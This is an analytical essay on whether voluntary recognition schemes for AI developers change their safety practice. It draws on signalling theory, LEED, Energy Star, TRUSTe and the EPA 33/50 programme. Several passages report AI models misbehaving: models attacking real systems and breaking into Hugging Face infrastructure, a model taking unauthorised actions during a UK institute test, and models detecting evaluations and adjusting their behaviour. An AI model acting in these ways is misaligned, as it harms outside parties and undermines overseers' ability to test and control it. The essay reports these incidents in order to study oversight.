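# Do Awards, Ratings and Voluntary Labels Change Safety Practice at AI Developers?

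## What is voluntary recognition, and who gives it to AI developers?

Voluntary recognition is public credit that a company receives for its conduct under an arrangement that no law requires. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers receive it from governments, standards bodies, campaign groups, academics and private firms that run award programmes. A *recognition scheme* is any such arrangement, whether an award, endorsement, label, rating or pledge. Much of the attention falls on frontier developers, the few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general-purpose models.

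The people who run such schemes generally want to encourage safer behaviour as well as give credit for it. They expect a company to take more care if it can gain or lose reputation over safety. Testing that expectation requires some agreement on what counts as safer behaviour. It also requires caution in crediting a scheme for its members' good behaviour, since they may have behaved well before joining.

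### Five kinds of scheme

An award is a prize that an organiser gives to chosen entrants, normally for past work. The Business Intelligence Group's *2026 Artificial Intelligence Excellence Awards* (2026) had winners in 36 industries and more than 15 countries. Adversa AI (2026), a winner in the "Safety and Alignment" category, sells an adversarial testing platform that continuously attacks a customer's AI system to find where it fails. Adversa AI says that AI experts and business executives judge the entries. Because the company does not build frontier models, its prize shows little about how the large developers behave.

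An endorsement is public approval by a respected person or body, without a fixed standard. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed a set of safety commitments at an international summit in Seoul, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, said he was pleased. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that he singled out their commitments to halt their models. He gave his approval before anyone could know whether the companies would keep their promises.

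A label is a mark that a firm may display after meeting a stated standard. One consumer-facing example is the Digital Trust Label, which the Swiss Digital Initiative developed for digital services. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compared ten instruments of AI governance, from United Nations guidance to the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, partly on whether each gives buyers a signal they can use. Only the Digital Trust Label scored "strong", while three others scored "partial" and six "none". The paper argues for independent certification, so its scoring may not be neutral, but it suggests that labels ordinary buyers would notice are still rare in AI.

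A rating is a score or grade that an outsider publishes, whether or not the firm asked for one. The best-known current example is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which volunteer experts grade nine developers. An earlier, simpler one dates from autumn 2023, when the UK government published 42 best practices for frontier AI and six companies released safety policies on the same day. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues gave each policy 0, 1 or 2 points per practice. Anthropic came first with 82% of the possible points and Meta last with 48%.

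A pledge is a public promise about future conduct, with no legal penalty for breaking it. The Seoul commitments are a pledge. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework, which is a policy on how the developer will test for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. They also promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. In the extreme, they promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived plain-text copy, does not provide for an inspector or a penalty. Companies need only explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing their risks and their adherence. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), had added further signatories by February 2025.

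The table compares the five examples. Its entries on who pays for awards and labels describe the usual commercial practice for schemes of that type.

| Scheme and example | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who pays | Can the firm lose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award: AI Excellence Awards | The organiser | Judges | Commonly the entrants, through entry fees | Rarely, since a prize marks past work |
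| Endorsement: Bengio on the Seoul commitments | Nobody; the endorser uses his own judgement | Nobody | Normally nobody | Only if the endorser publicly changes his mind |
| Label: Digital Trust Label | The label's owner | An outside auditor | Usually the applicant | Usually yes, through a failed audit or an expired certificate |
| Rating: AI Safety Index | The rater | A panel of outside experts | The rater, with reviewers who volunteer their time | Yes, the grade can fall in the next edition |
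| Pledge: Seoul commitments | A common text, but each firm sets its own risk thresholds | No named checker | Each signatory bears its own costs | The text has no procedure for removal |

Labels and ratings regularly include third-party verification, a check by a body that is neither the firm nor its trade association, while endorsements and pledges do not. Ratings can also embarrass a company that never applied. A developer that expects to do badly can choose not to apply for an award or a label, but the Future of Life Institute grades companies even if they do not answer its questions.

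Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create their own safety standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body would set standards for the companies that founded it.

### A ladder from words to outcomes

Safety behaviour here means anything a developer does to lower the chance that its models cause serious harm, either through misuse or by acting against instructions. Outsiders see only part of this behaviour, and some of what they see is much easier to produce than the rest. The evidence can be arranged in five ascending levels: words, disclosures, procedures, costly decisions and outcomes.

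*Words* are at the bottom because a company gives up almost nothing by issuing them. When Anthropic floated a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development, Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa as saying, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down." Anthropic's statement alone could not show whether he was right, because either a sincere or an insincere company could have written it.

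*Disclosures* commit a company to something that others can examine and later hold against it. By December 2025, twelve developers had published safety frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve documents set conditions for halting deployment of a model, and eight for halting its development. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a firm documenting its systems' weaknesses also reveals them to regulators, plaintiffs and competitors, while a rival that discloses nothing avoids this risk.

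Even so, a document is weak evidence of conduct. In the 2023 scorecard, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues graded what the companies had written. Anthropic lost points partly because it seemed to have read a question about training data as one about user data. All six companies met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", so the reviewers suspected that the government had worded it too loosely. A company can raise this kind of score by writing a fuller answer without changing its conduct.

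*Procedures* are the tests a developer runs, the staff it assigns and the security it maintains. The gap between this rung and the ones below can be large. At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access in late April 2024. More recent examples are more substantial. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April 2026 and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a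 model, and automatically pauses the model if they cannot resolve the alert in that time.

Most of what the public knows about such procedures comes from the companies. To address this, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to giving outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators could then verify whether Anthropic follows its own safety practices and report incidents.

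*Costly decisions* are those in which a developer gives up time, revenue or competitive position for safety. The clearest cases are delaying a model and withholding one. In November 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft and to improve its alignment. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) welcomes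 Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

When a company makes a sacrifice for something, that is good evidence that it cares about it, but not that recognition made it care. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, both paused some training in the summer of 2026. Nolan attributed the pauses to incidents in which the companies' models had attacked real systems. Some people in the industry instead credited an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of leading developers asked the US government to help build a way of slowing development if needed. Neither explanation involves an award or grade.

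*Outcomes* are at the top, since preventing harm is the purpose of everything below. They include incidents like those of July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI's models broke into the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face. But outcomes are also the hardest evidence to use. Severe incidents are rare, so a year without one may be due more to luck than to care. Reporting is also patchy. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that the United States has no standard, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures. A developer that looks hard for incidents and publishes them can appear more dangerous than one that does neither. The most useful evidence about recognition is therefore likely to come from procedures and costly decisions.

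### Additionality, selection, signalling and greenwashing

If a scheme's members behave better than other companies, the scheme may or may not be the cause. Economists and environmental policy researchers have names for the possible explanations.

Additionality is the part of a firm's good conduct that would not have happened without the scheme. If an employer starts paying staff to cycle to work, paying those who already cycled produces no additional cycling.

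A selection effect is a difference between members and non-members that existed before the scheme and explains who joined. Members of running clubs are fitter than their neighbours, but many of them joined because they already liked to run.

Signalling means taking a visible action that requires money or effort so that outsiders can infer a quality they cannot see. A builder who guarantees a roof for twenty years gives the customer evidence of good workmanship, because a careless builder could not afford to make the same offer.

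Greenwashing is giving a falsely good impression of environmental conduct, as when a company prints leaves on the packaging of a product that is no cleaner than before. The counterpart in AI is safetywashing. A developer can do it without lying outright, by publicising something true but minor and letting the public conclude that its safety practice is better than it is.

### Competition for safety, or cheap reputation?

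Supporters of recognition believe it can get companies to compete on safety. Amodei says Anthropic has aimed since its founding to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, and so to create a "race to the top". Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues hoped their scores would encourage the same race from outside the companies, and the Future of Life Institute publishes its grades to create reputational pressure.

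An economic argument supports this hope. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, of whom 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially. Only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. If investors want to back careful companies but cannot tell which ones they are, a reliable mark could direct money to those companies.

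Some of this competition may already be happening. Nolan observed that after the summer pauses, Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be competing to show which was more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, as saying that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". Tegmark is assessing his own institute's work, and influencing discussions does not necessarily change decisions.

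Sceptics answer that recognition lets a company gain the trust of customers, recruits and legislators in return for things it would have done anyway, or for promises it can revise later. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks. He argues that bank regulators have an effect because serious government penalties back them up. He also remarks that Amodei's worries had not been enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market flotation.

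Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, doubts that Anthropic's example led rival laboratories to adopt similar safety frameworks, because shared pressure from regulators could explain their adoption equally well. The French developer Mistral, which received a failing grade in the AI Safety Index, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights so that customers can adapt and secure the models themselves. If Mistral is right, competing for a better grade could move developers towards the rater's idea of safety without making anyone safer.

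Both camps see a role for law. Amodei wants governments to require other frontier companies to accept embedded evaluators, and his November essay proposed federal legislation on testing and auditing, as Lotz reported. Papakonstantinou and colleagues present certification as a complement to regulation. The camps disagree mainly about what a company will do for its reputation once the behaviour becomes expensive, and each can find support in the events of 2026. By July, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if they approached certain red lines. Four months later, Anthropic delayed its next model even though no law required it to.

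## Why would recognition change what a developer does?

A developer can ignore a safety grade without consequence unless somebody it depends on acts on the grade. Recognition therefore works only if people such as customers, staff, investors or rivals notice it, believe it and respond in a way that affects the company.

Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, takes the same view of pollution. He expects altruism to be rare among companies because shareholders tend to remove managers who sacrifice profit. He therefore looks for outside pressures that make harm expensive to the firm causing it. He makes an exception for privately held firms whose owners accept lower returns. Anthropic fits that exception less easily since it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

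### Customers

Customers are the best-documented channel. Energy Star is a US government label for energy-efficient products, and *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022) found that certified refrigerators sell at a premium of 1% to 6%. The most sophisticated buyers ignore the label and read the detailed energy information, while a large share ignore both. The rest rely on the label and pay far more for it than they can expect to save on energy, so a label can evidently earn money even if most customers don't understand it.

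The evidence on AI comes mainly from experiments, and it is mixed. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), people who chose to use a personalised AI service were on average willing to overpay for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. The paper warns that many real labels cannot send such a strong signal. No safety certificate can promise that a model will never cause harm. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews earlier studies of whether labels raise trust. Two of them found no effect, and another found that labels raise trust only in systems that people do not already trust much.

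Even a label that changes opinions may not change behaviour. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to flatter them. Explicit warnings made participants see the chatbot as less objective, but had little effect on how much its advice swayed them. Awards are the opposite of warnings, so the result may not apply to them.

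The clearest case outside the laboratory came in February 2026, when the Pentagon dropped Anthropic after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on military use. The next day, Anthropic's Claude app was the most downloaded in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). OpenAI had taken over the work, and US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% in one day, according to data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower reported in Lee's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (2026). Claude's US downloads rose 37% and then 51% on consecutive days, and its in-app subscription revenue rose by about a quarter each day.

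These figures cover only a few days, and ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times larger than Claude's. Users were also reacting to news about military contracts, not to an award or rating. And the Pentagon, a very large customer, punished Anthropic for the same decision that app users rewarded. The Pentagon deal was worth up to $200 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*).

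Organisations that buy AI in bulk may be a steadier audience for safety ratings and labels than app users, since they can employ people to compare suppliers and can require a certificate in a contract. The testing firm Artificial Analysis launched a safety index on 1 December 2026, partly for such buyers, to help users and decision-makers choose models (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). The index is too recent to have had a measurable effect on sales.

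### Staff and internal advocates

The few people who can train frontier models can change employers. If they prefer to work for a careful company, a poor safety reputation will make hiring slower or more expensive. Lenox describes this effect in polluting industries, where protests and boycotts make it harder to recruit and keep good employees. The open letter from more than 1,100 AI employees suggests that many of them care about the pace of development. But a researcher choosing between two developers probably knows people at both and may trust their accounts over an outsider's grade, so recognition matters most to recruits who lack such contacts.

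Recognition can also help a developer's own staff argue for safety work. A safety manager who wants more staff for testing has a better case if a rival has just received a higher grade for it. Max Tegmark was presumably describing this effect when he said that the Future of Life Institute's survey was influencing internal discussions. He also told Axios that companies had shown little or no interest in the survey at first, but that more than half completed the latest one.

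However, a company can complete a survey without giving its safety staff more power. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes a former OpenAI employee who described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewing papers and blog posts before publication. This is one anonymous account, but if it is typical, the people who manage a company's image have a lot of control over what raters see, and a poor grade may increase their influence as much as the safety team's.

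### Investors, insurers and regulators

Investors can reward safety only if they can judge it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a survey of venture capitalists in which just 27% said they had in-house expertise in responsible AI. The paper compares this situation to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good products from bad discount every seller's claims, so careful firms cannot recover what they spend on quality.

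However, investors may be willing to fund frontier developers that lack a credible safety mark. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement criticising Anthropic's risk-taking. The next day Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its stock-market flotation, according to the centre's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The statement may have come too late to affect the price.

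An insurer could charge a recognised developer less for liability cover, but it would need a record of past losses to set a fair discount, and severe AI incidents are still rare. Recognition might also help in court, since Lenox notes that following an industry's standard practices can be evidence of due diligence, even for a firm with a poor record. Hiscott and Hendrycks report new lawsuits over loss of control of AI systems, so this protection may be becoming more valuable. However, it could attract developers with poor safety records. Lenox and his colleague Andrew King found this kind of adverse selection in the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which more polluting companies were more likely to join.

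Regulators matter too, because companies may join a scheme in the hope of forestalling stricter rules.

### Rivals

Rivalry works only if outsiders can tell companies apart. Lenox argues that when they cannot, activists attack large, visible firms, and careful firms suffer for the failures of careless ones. After the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, the share prices of other chemical companies also fell. A shared reputation gives each company a reason to want its rivals to be safer, but also a reason to let others pay for the improvement.

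A public ranking makes it easier to distinguish one company's reputation from another's. In the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, Meta rose from sixth to fourth place and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Axios reported that xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades and that none of them had answered the index's questionnaire. Not responding may have lowered their grades, since the reviewers relied partly on what companies disclosed. But it also suggests that the ranking mostly creates competition among companies that already want to do well in it.

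Recognition seems most likely to influence a frontier developer through large buyers, scarce researchers and close rivals. All three can compare companies and quickly put one at a disadvantage. The case that insurers would also influence developers rests more on analogy with other industries.

### When does a mark separate careful firms from careless ones?

A company can add up the rewards of recognition, whatever their source, and compare them with the cost of earning it. Spence (1973) analysed a similar choice in *Job Market Signaling*, where workers decide whether to pay for an education that employers can see.

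In his example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, but an employer cannot tell them apart before hiring. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anybody with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. A less productive worker who studied would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the wage of 1 available without studying. A more productive worker who studies keeps 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so only the more productive workers study. The employer's belief that educated workers produce more turns out to be right, and nobody has a reason to change, even though education in this example has not made anyone more productive.

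The signal works because it is easier for the better worker to send. If it were equally easy for the worse worker, both would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Publishing a safety policy has this weakness, since a careless developer can write one about as easily as a careful one. Giving outside testers free access is a better candidate, because a company with something to hide should have more to lose by it.

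In Spence's model, employers can see how much education a worker has, but outsiders usually cannot see whether an AI developer complies with a standard, so a model of safety recognition has to allow for faking. Suppose recognition is worth 10 to a firm. Real compliance costs a careful firm 4, because it already has most of the necessary staff and habits, and costs a careless firm 14. Faking costs either firm 1. Inspectors catch a faker with probability *q*, in which case it loses the recognition and pays another 5.

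Real compliance then leaves the careful firm with a gain of 6 and the careless firm with a loss of 4. Staying out yields 0. For both firms, faking yields

10(1 − *q*) − 1 − 5*q* = 9 − 15*q*.

Each firm picks whichever option pays best.

| Chance of catching a faker (*q*) | Faking yields | Careful firm | Careless firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | More than 6 | Fakes | Fakes |
| Between 0.2 and 0.6 | Between 0 and 6 | Complies | Fakes |
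| Above 0.6 | Less than 0 | Complies | Stays out |

When *q* is above 0.6, the mark is perfectly informative, because every firm that holds it is careful. Yet the careless firm is no safer than it was before the scheme existed. With the numbers above, the careful firm spends 4 only to get the recognition, so its compliance is additional. But if the same practices also saved it 5 by preventing costly incidents, it would have adopted them without the scheme. The mark would then be just as informative, but neither firm would have improved its practice because of it. Customers could still benefit by using the mark to take their business to the careful firm.

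The careless firm will reform only if recognition is worth more than the 14 that compliance costs and the checks are strong. If recognition is worth 16, complying yields 2 and faking yields 15 − 21*q*, so the firm complies only if *q* is above about 0.62.

Raising the value of recognition can encourage faking if the value stays below that point. Suppose *q* is 0.65. When recognition is worth 10, the careless firm would lose 0.75 by faking, so it stays out. If the value rises to 13, the firm would gain 0.3 by faking and still lose 1 by really complying, so it fakes.

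Nobody knows the value of *q* for frontier AI, but there are reasons to think it is low. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), who advocate outside checks, point out in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public learned of the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. That disclosure also counts in the companies' favour. Testing is difficult too. According to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, advanced models increasingly detect that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, so an inspector could miss a fault even at a company that cooperates fully.

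The model's most important omission is that a label's value depends on who holds it. Spence's employers revise their beliefs and adjust wages as they see how educated workers perform, and buyers of AI could do the same. Suppose a label is worth 10 if all its holders are careful, and proportionately less as fakers join. With *q* at 0.4 and equal numbers of careful and careless firms, 60% of the fakers escape detection, so about five in eight holders are careful and the value drops to 6.25. The careful firm's gain falls from 6 to 2.25. With three careless firms for every careful one, the value drops to about 3.6, which is less than the 4 a careful firm spends. Careful firms would then do better to leave, and once they had all left, the label would be worth nothing.

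The model also leaves out reputation over time. Spence deliberately studied people who, like job seekers, enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals. Frontier developers deal with the same customers, officials and researchers year after year, so one caught faking might lose far more than 5. If others can detect faking, this should make developers more honest than the model predicts.

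Finally, the model treats compliance as all or nothing. Real firms also decide how much to do and which parts of a standard to work on, and recognition can distort both decisions.

### Effort gathers just above the pass mark

A firm that gets the same label for barely meeting a standard as for far exceeding it has little reason to exceed it. Houde's study of refrigerators shows this. From 2004 to 2008, Energy Star required a refrigerator to use 15% less electricity than the legal maximum, and from April 2008 it required 20% less. Most models only just met either the legal standard or the Energy Star requirement. When the government announced a stricter requirement, within the year manufacturers brought out models that met it, and they later withdrew those that no longer qualified. They offered few models that exceeded the current requirement unless a stricter one was coming.

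The Energy Star label raised efficiency, since a growing share of models met its requirement over time. It may also have held back the most efficient models. In *The Incidence of Coarse Certification*, Houde argues that a pass-or-fail certificate can crowd out high-quality products. Customers who look only for the label will not pay extra for a refrigerator that greatly exceeds the requirement.

The problem remains when a label has several levels. Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design (LEED), a certificate for green buildings, gives points for features such as efficient lighting and low water use. *Performance or Marketing Benefits?* (Matisoff, Noonan and Mazzolini, 2014) examined a version that required 33 points for Silver, 39 for Gold and 52 for Platinum. Of 5,238 buildings, 48 scored 38 points and 523 scored 39.

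To estimate what builders would have done without these lines, Matisoff and colleagues removed the scores nearest each line and fitted a smooth curve to the rest. They concluded that almost 19% of the buildings scored higher than they otherwise would have. But the improvement was small. They estimated a total of 1,570 to 4,190 extra points, which is less than one point per building, on an average score of about 37. Some builders at 39 points might also have gone further if Gold had not been a convenient place to stop, and the method counts them as having improved. Even so, the near absence of buildings at 38 points is good evidence that many builders did a little more to reach Gold.

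AI developers could be expected to respond the same way. If a certificate required two weeks of outside testing before release, a company that had planned one week might extend it, and a company that had planned four might cut back. Whether safety improved overall would depend on how many companies did each.

### Effort moves towards what the scheme measures

A builder short of LEED points can also choose which categories to earn them in. In *Does LEED Certification Save Energy?*, Clay, Severnini and Sun (2021) compared 60 US federal buildings that earned the certificate after a refit with similar uncertified buildings, using energy data from before and after. Saving energy was an explicit government goal. On average the certified buildings used 3.0% less energy, but the margin of error ran from 12.0% less to 6.0% more, so there may have been no saving.

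Energy use varied widely with how buildings earned their points, which the total score did not show. Buildings with an energy score one standard deviation higher used 12.6% less energy, while those with higher water scores tended to be less energy-efficient. Clay and colleagues suggest that managers with limited budgets earned some of their points from water and other features instead of energy. They also note that uncertified federal buildings were becoming more efficient over the same period, which would narrow the gap between certified and uncertified buildings.

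LEED gives points for energy, but the distortion is worse when a scheme cannot measure something important at all. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the general theory, using the example of teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. Critics of such pay feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, a worker divides limited attention among several tasks. Rewarding one task gives the worker a reason to spend less time on the others. The harder those other tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measurable one should be. In some cases, a fixed wage with no bonus is best.

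An invented example shows how recognition for safety could make a model less safe. A developer's safety team spends 50 hours a week on making a model refuse dangerous requests and 50 on preventing it from escaping human control. Suppose the safety benefit is the product of the two numbers, because a model that fails badly in either respect is dangerous. The benefit is then 50 × 50 = 2,500. After a new award is introduced that measures only refusals, the team increases its work to 120 hours a week, spending 100 on refusals and 20 on control. The benefit falls to 100 × 20 = 2,000, even though the company's published score has gone up.

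The new Artificial Analysis index could create this kind of pressure. It combines five tests of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. But Artificial Analysis introduces it by citing recent incidents in which models caused harm while persistently pursuing a goal, which is a different problem from answering a dangerous question. The firm presents the index as a first step. If buyers treat it as a measure of safety in general, developers will have a reason to prioritize refusals over keeping models under control.

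The AI Safety Index covers much more, with 37 indicators in six categories, including companies' plans for keeping control of very advanced systems. This breadth reduces the distortion but does not remove it. The reviewers rely largely on public documents and companies' own disclosures, so a company may get less credit for careful work it keeps confidential, perhaps for security reasons, than for work it publishes.

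Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, so that a reward for one does not draw time from the other. A developer could have one team prepare for outside ratings and another, with a protected budget, work on control. Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that an employer can encourage a task by weakening the rewards for competing tasks. At an AI company, safety work often competes with releasing products quickly, and a safety award does not reduce what the company earns from quick releases.

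## How can one tell whether a scheme caused the behaviour it rewards?

Nobody can observe what a scheme's members would have done without it. Researchers have to estimate this by comparison, such as with the members' earlier behaviour or the behaviour of firms that never joined, and the choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion.

### One set of scores, five answers

Suppose an inspector scores the safety practice of two groups of companies out of 100 each year for three years. The first group scores 50, 60 and 75, and joins a recognition scheme after the second year. The second group never joins and scores 25, 30 and 40. The table shows five ways to estimate the scheme's effect on its members' scores.

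| Method | Assumption about the members without the scheme | Their third-year score would have been | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-sectional comparison | They would have scored the same as non-members | 40 | 35 |
| Before-and-after comparison | They would have stayed at their second-year score | 60 | 15 |
| Difference-in-differences | They would have gained as many points as non-members | 70 | 5 |
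| Difference-in-differences, adjusted for earlier trends | They would also have kept their earlier lead in growth | 75 | 0 |
| Difference-in-differences in percentages | They would have improved by the same percentage as non-members | 80 | −5 |

Most of the 35-point gap that a scheme's organiser might well advertise is a selection effect, because the members were already 30 points ahead before they joined. The before-and-after comparison avoids this problem by comparing members with themselves, but it attributes the whole 15-point gain to the scheme, even though the members gained 10 points the year before without any scheme.

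Difference-in-differences subtracts the non-members' gain of 10 points from the members' gain of 15, leaving 5. This removes the effect of anything that helps both groups equally, such as a new law or a better testing tool. The method assumes that both groups would have gained equally without the scheme. That is doubtful here, because members gained 10 points between the first and second years and non-members gained 5. If members would have kept gaining 5 points more anyway, that accounts for the whole difference, and no effect can be attributed to the scheme. However, one earlier year of change is weak evidence of a trend.

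In percentages, the two groups did move in parallel at first, with both improving by 20%. The non-members then improved by a third and the members by only a quarter, so the scheme appears to have done slight harm. Neither scale is clearly correct. Companies close to the maximum score may find each further point harder to gain, which would make a useful scheme look worse than it is.

All five methods also assume that the scheme has no effect on non-members. If 3 of the non-members' 10 points came from trying to keep up with members, the true effect on members would be 8, but difference-in-differences would still give 5. The problem is worse when a scheme works because firms fear a law. Non-members face the same threat, so both groups may improve together.

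### Careful and careless firms both have reasons to join

Firms may join an environmental scheme to save money or win customers, but *Evaluating the effectiveness of EPA voluntary programs* (2014) also mentions a more cynical motive, concealing poor performance. A simple comparison of members with non-members exaggerates the scheme's effect if mostly clean firms join, and can hide a real improvement if mostly dirty firms do.

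Online privacy seals are a well-measured case of the second kind. In the 2000s a website could pay the certifier TRUSTe for a seal to display on its registration and checkout pages. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared TRUSTe's members with other popular sites, using ratings from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software gave each web form a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed sites' downloads on separate virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

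By these tests, 50 of the 924 certified sites (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of about half a million uncertified sites. An untrustworthy site was about 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to hold the seal. A customer who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

Certified sites might have failed more often because they were more complex and gave the software more to test. To check this, Edelman compared only sites with downloads or email sign-up forms, and TRUSTe's members still did worse. The membership also seems to have deteriorated. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 on TRUSTe's full list in January 2006. This trend is less certain, because Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later conduct. He suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good name,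 which worse sites then exploited while users were slow to notice.

A rival seal, BBBOnLine, had a better record. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the general rate. The difference was not statistically significant, so certified sites may have been no more trustworthy than others. BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, whereas TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. The stricter process was slow, and BBBOnLine issued only 631 certificates before it closed the programme to new applicants.

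In response to an earlier version of Edelman's study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. TRUSTe also objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. That objection has some force, since TRUSTe's rules did not cover how much email a site sent or what its downloads contained.

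Both sides could be right, because Edelman measured how good the members were and TRUSTe was describing how much they had changed. Suppose the average site scores 40, and a seal attracts sites that score 20 and raises them to 30. Its members would still be worse than average, even though the seal had improved all of them. Edelman cannot rule this out because he did not observe how sites behaved before certification.

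TRUSTe did not say how large the changes were, and some may have only reworded a privacy policy. Edelman pointed out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that the site Maxmoolah had held its certificate for at least 13 months. A single address given to Maxmoolah received 485 emails a week. Any changes TRUSTe required of the site had not stopped this heavy emailing, the practice users were most likely to mind.

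### The 33/50 programme

Researchers have studied the 33/50 programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for three decades without agreeing on how much it achieved. In February 1991 the EPA began inviting companies to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. The programme was named after its goals of cutting national releases by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, measured from 1988. Companies chose their own targets and faced no penalty for missing them. The EPA gave them publicity, with certificates of appreciation for joining and of achievement for very large cuts.

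This makes 33/50 similar to an AI safety pledge. The major difference is that the law already required factories to report their releases of these chemicals every year, whether or not they joined. Researchers could therefore compare members with non-members on the same measure.

Releases fell by 596 million pounds between 1988 and 1992, exceeding the EPA's interim goal of 490 million. But *Toxic Substances* (1994), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that about 40% of the reduction came before the programme started and that about 26% came from companies outside it.

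GAO's figures allow a rough difference-in-differences calculation. From 1990 to 1992, members cut their releases by 246 million pounds, or 34%, while non-members cut theirs by 22%. If members would also have cut theirs by 22% without the programme, their releases would have fallen by about 160 million pounds. The programme would then have caused a further cut of a little under 90 million pounds, about 15% of the headline figure.

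Even this remainder is uncertain. In the programme's first two years, releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 29%, against 12% for other reported chemicals, but the programme may not explain all of the difference. The EPA had deliberately chosen chemicals that new clean-air legislation was about to regulate, so companies had another reason to cut them first. Releases also fall when a factory makes less. In an EPA survey covering 1989 and 1990, nearly 70% of factories attributed at least part of the change in their emissions to changes in production.

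Economists then tried to correct for such differences statistically, but they disagree about whether the programme worked. Madhu Khanna has mostly found that it did, while Neha Khanna has mostly found that it did not.

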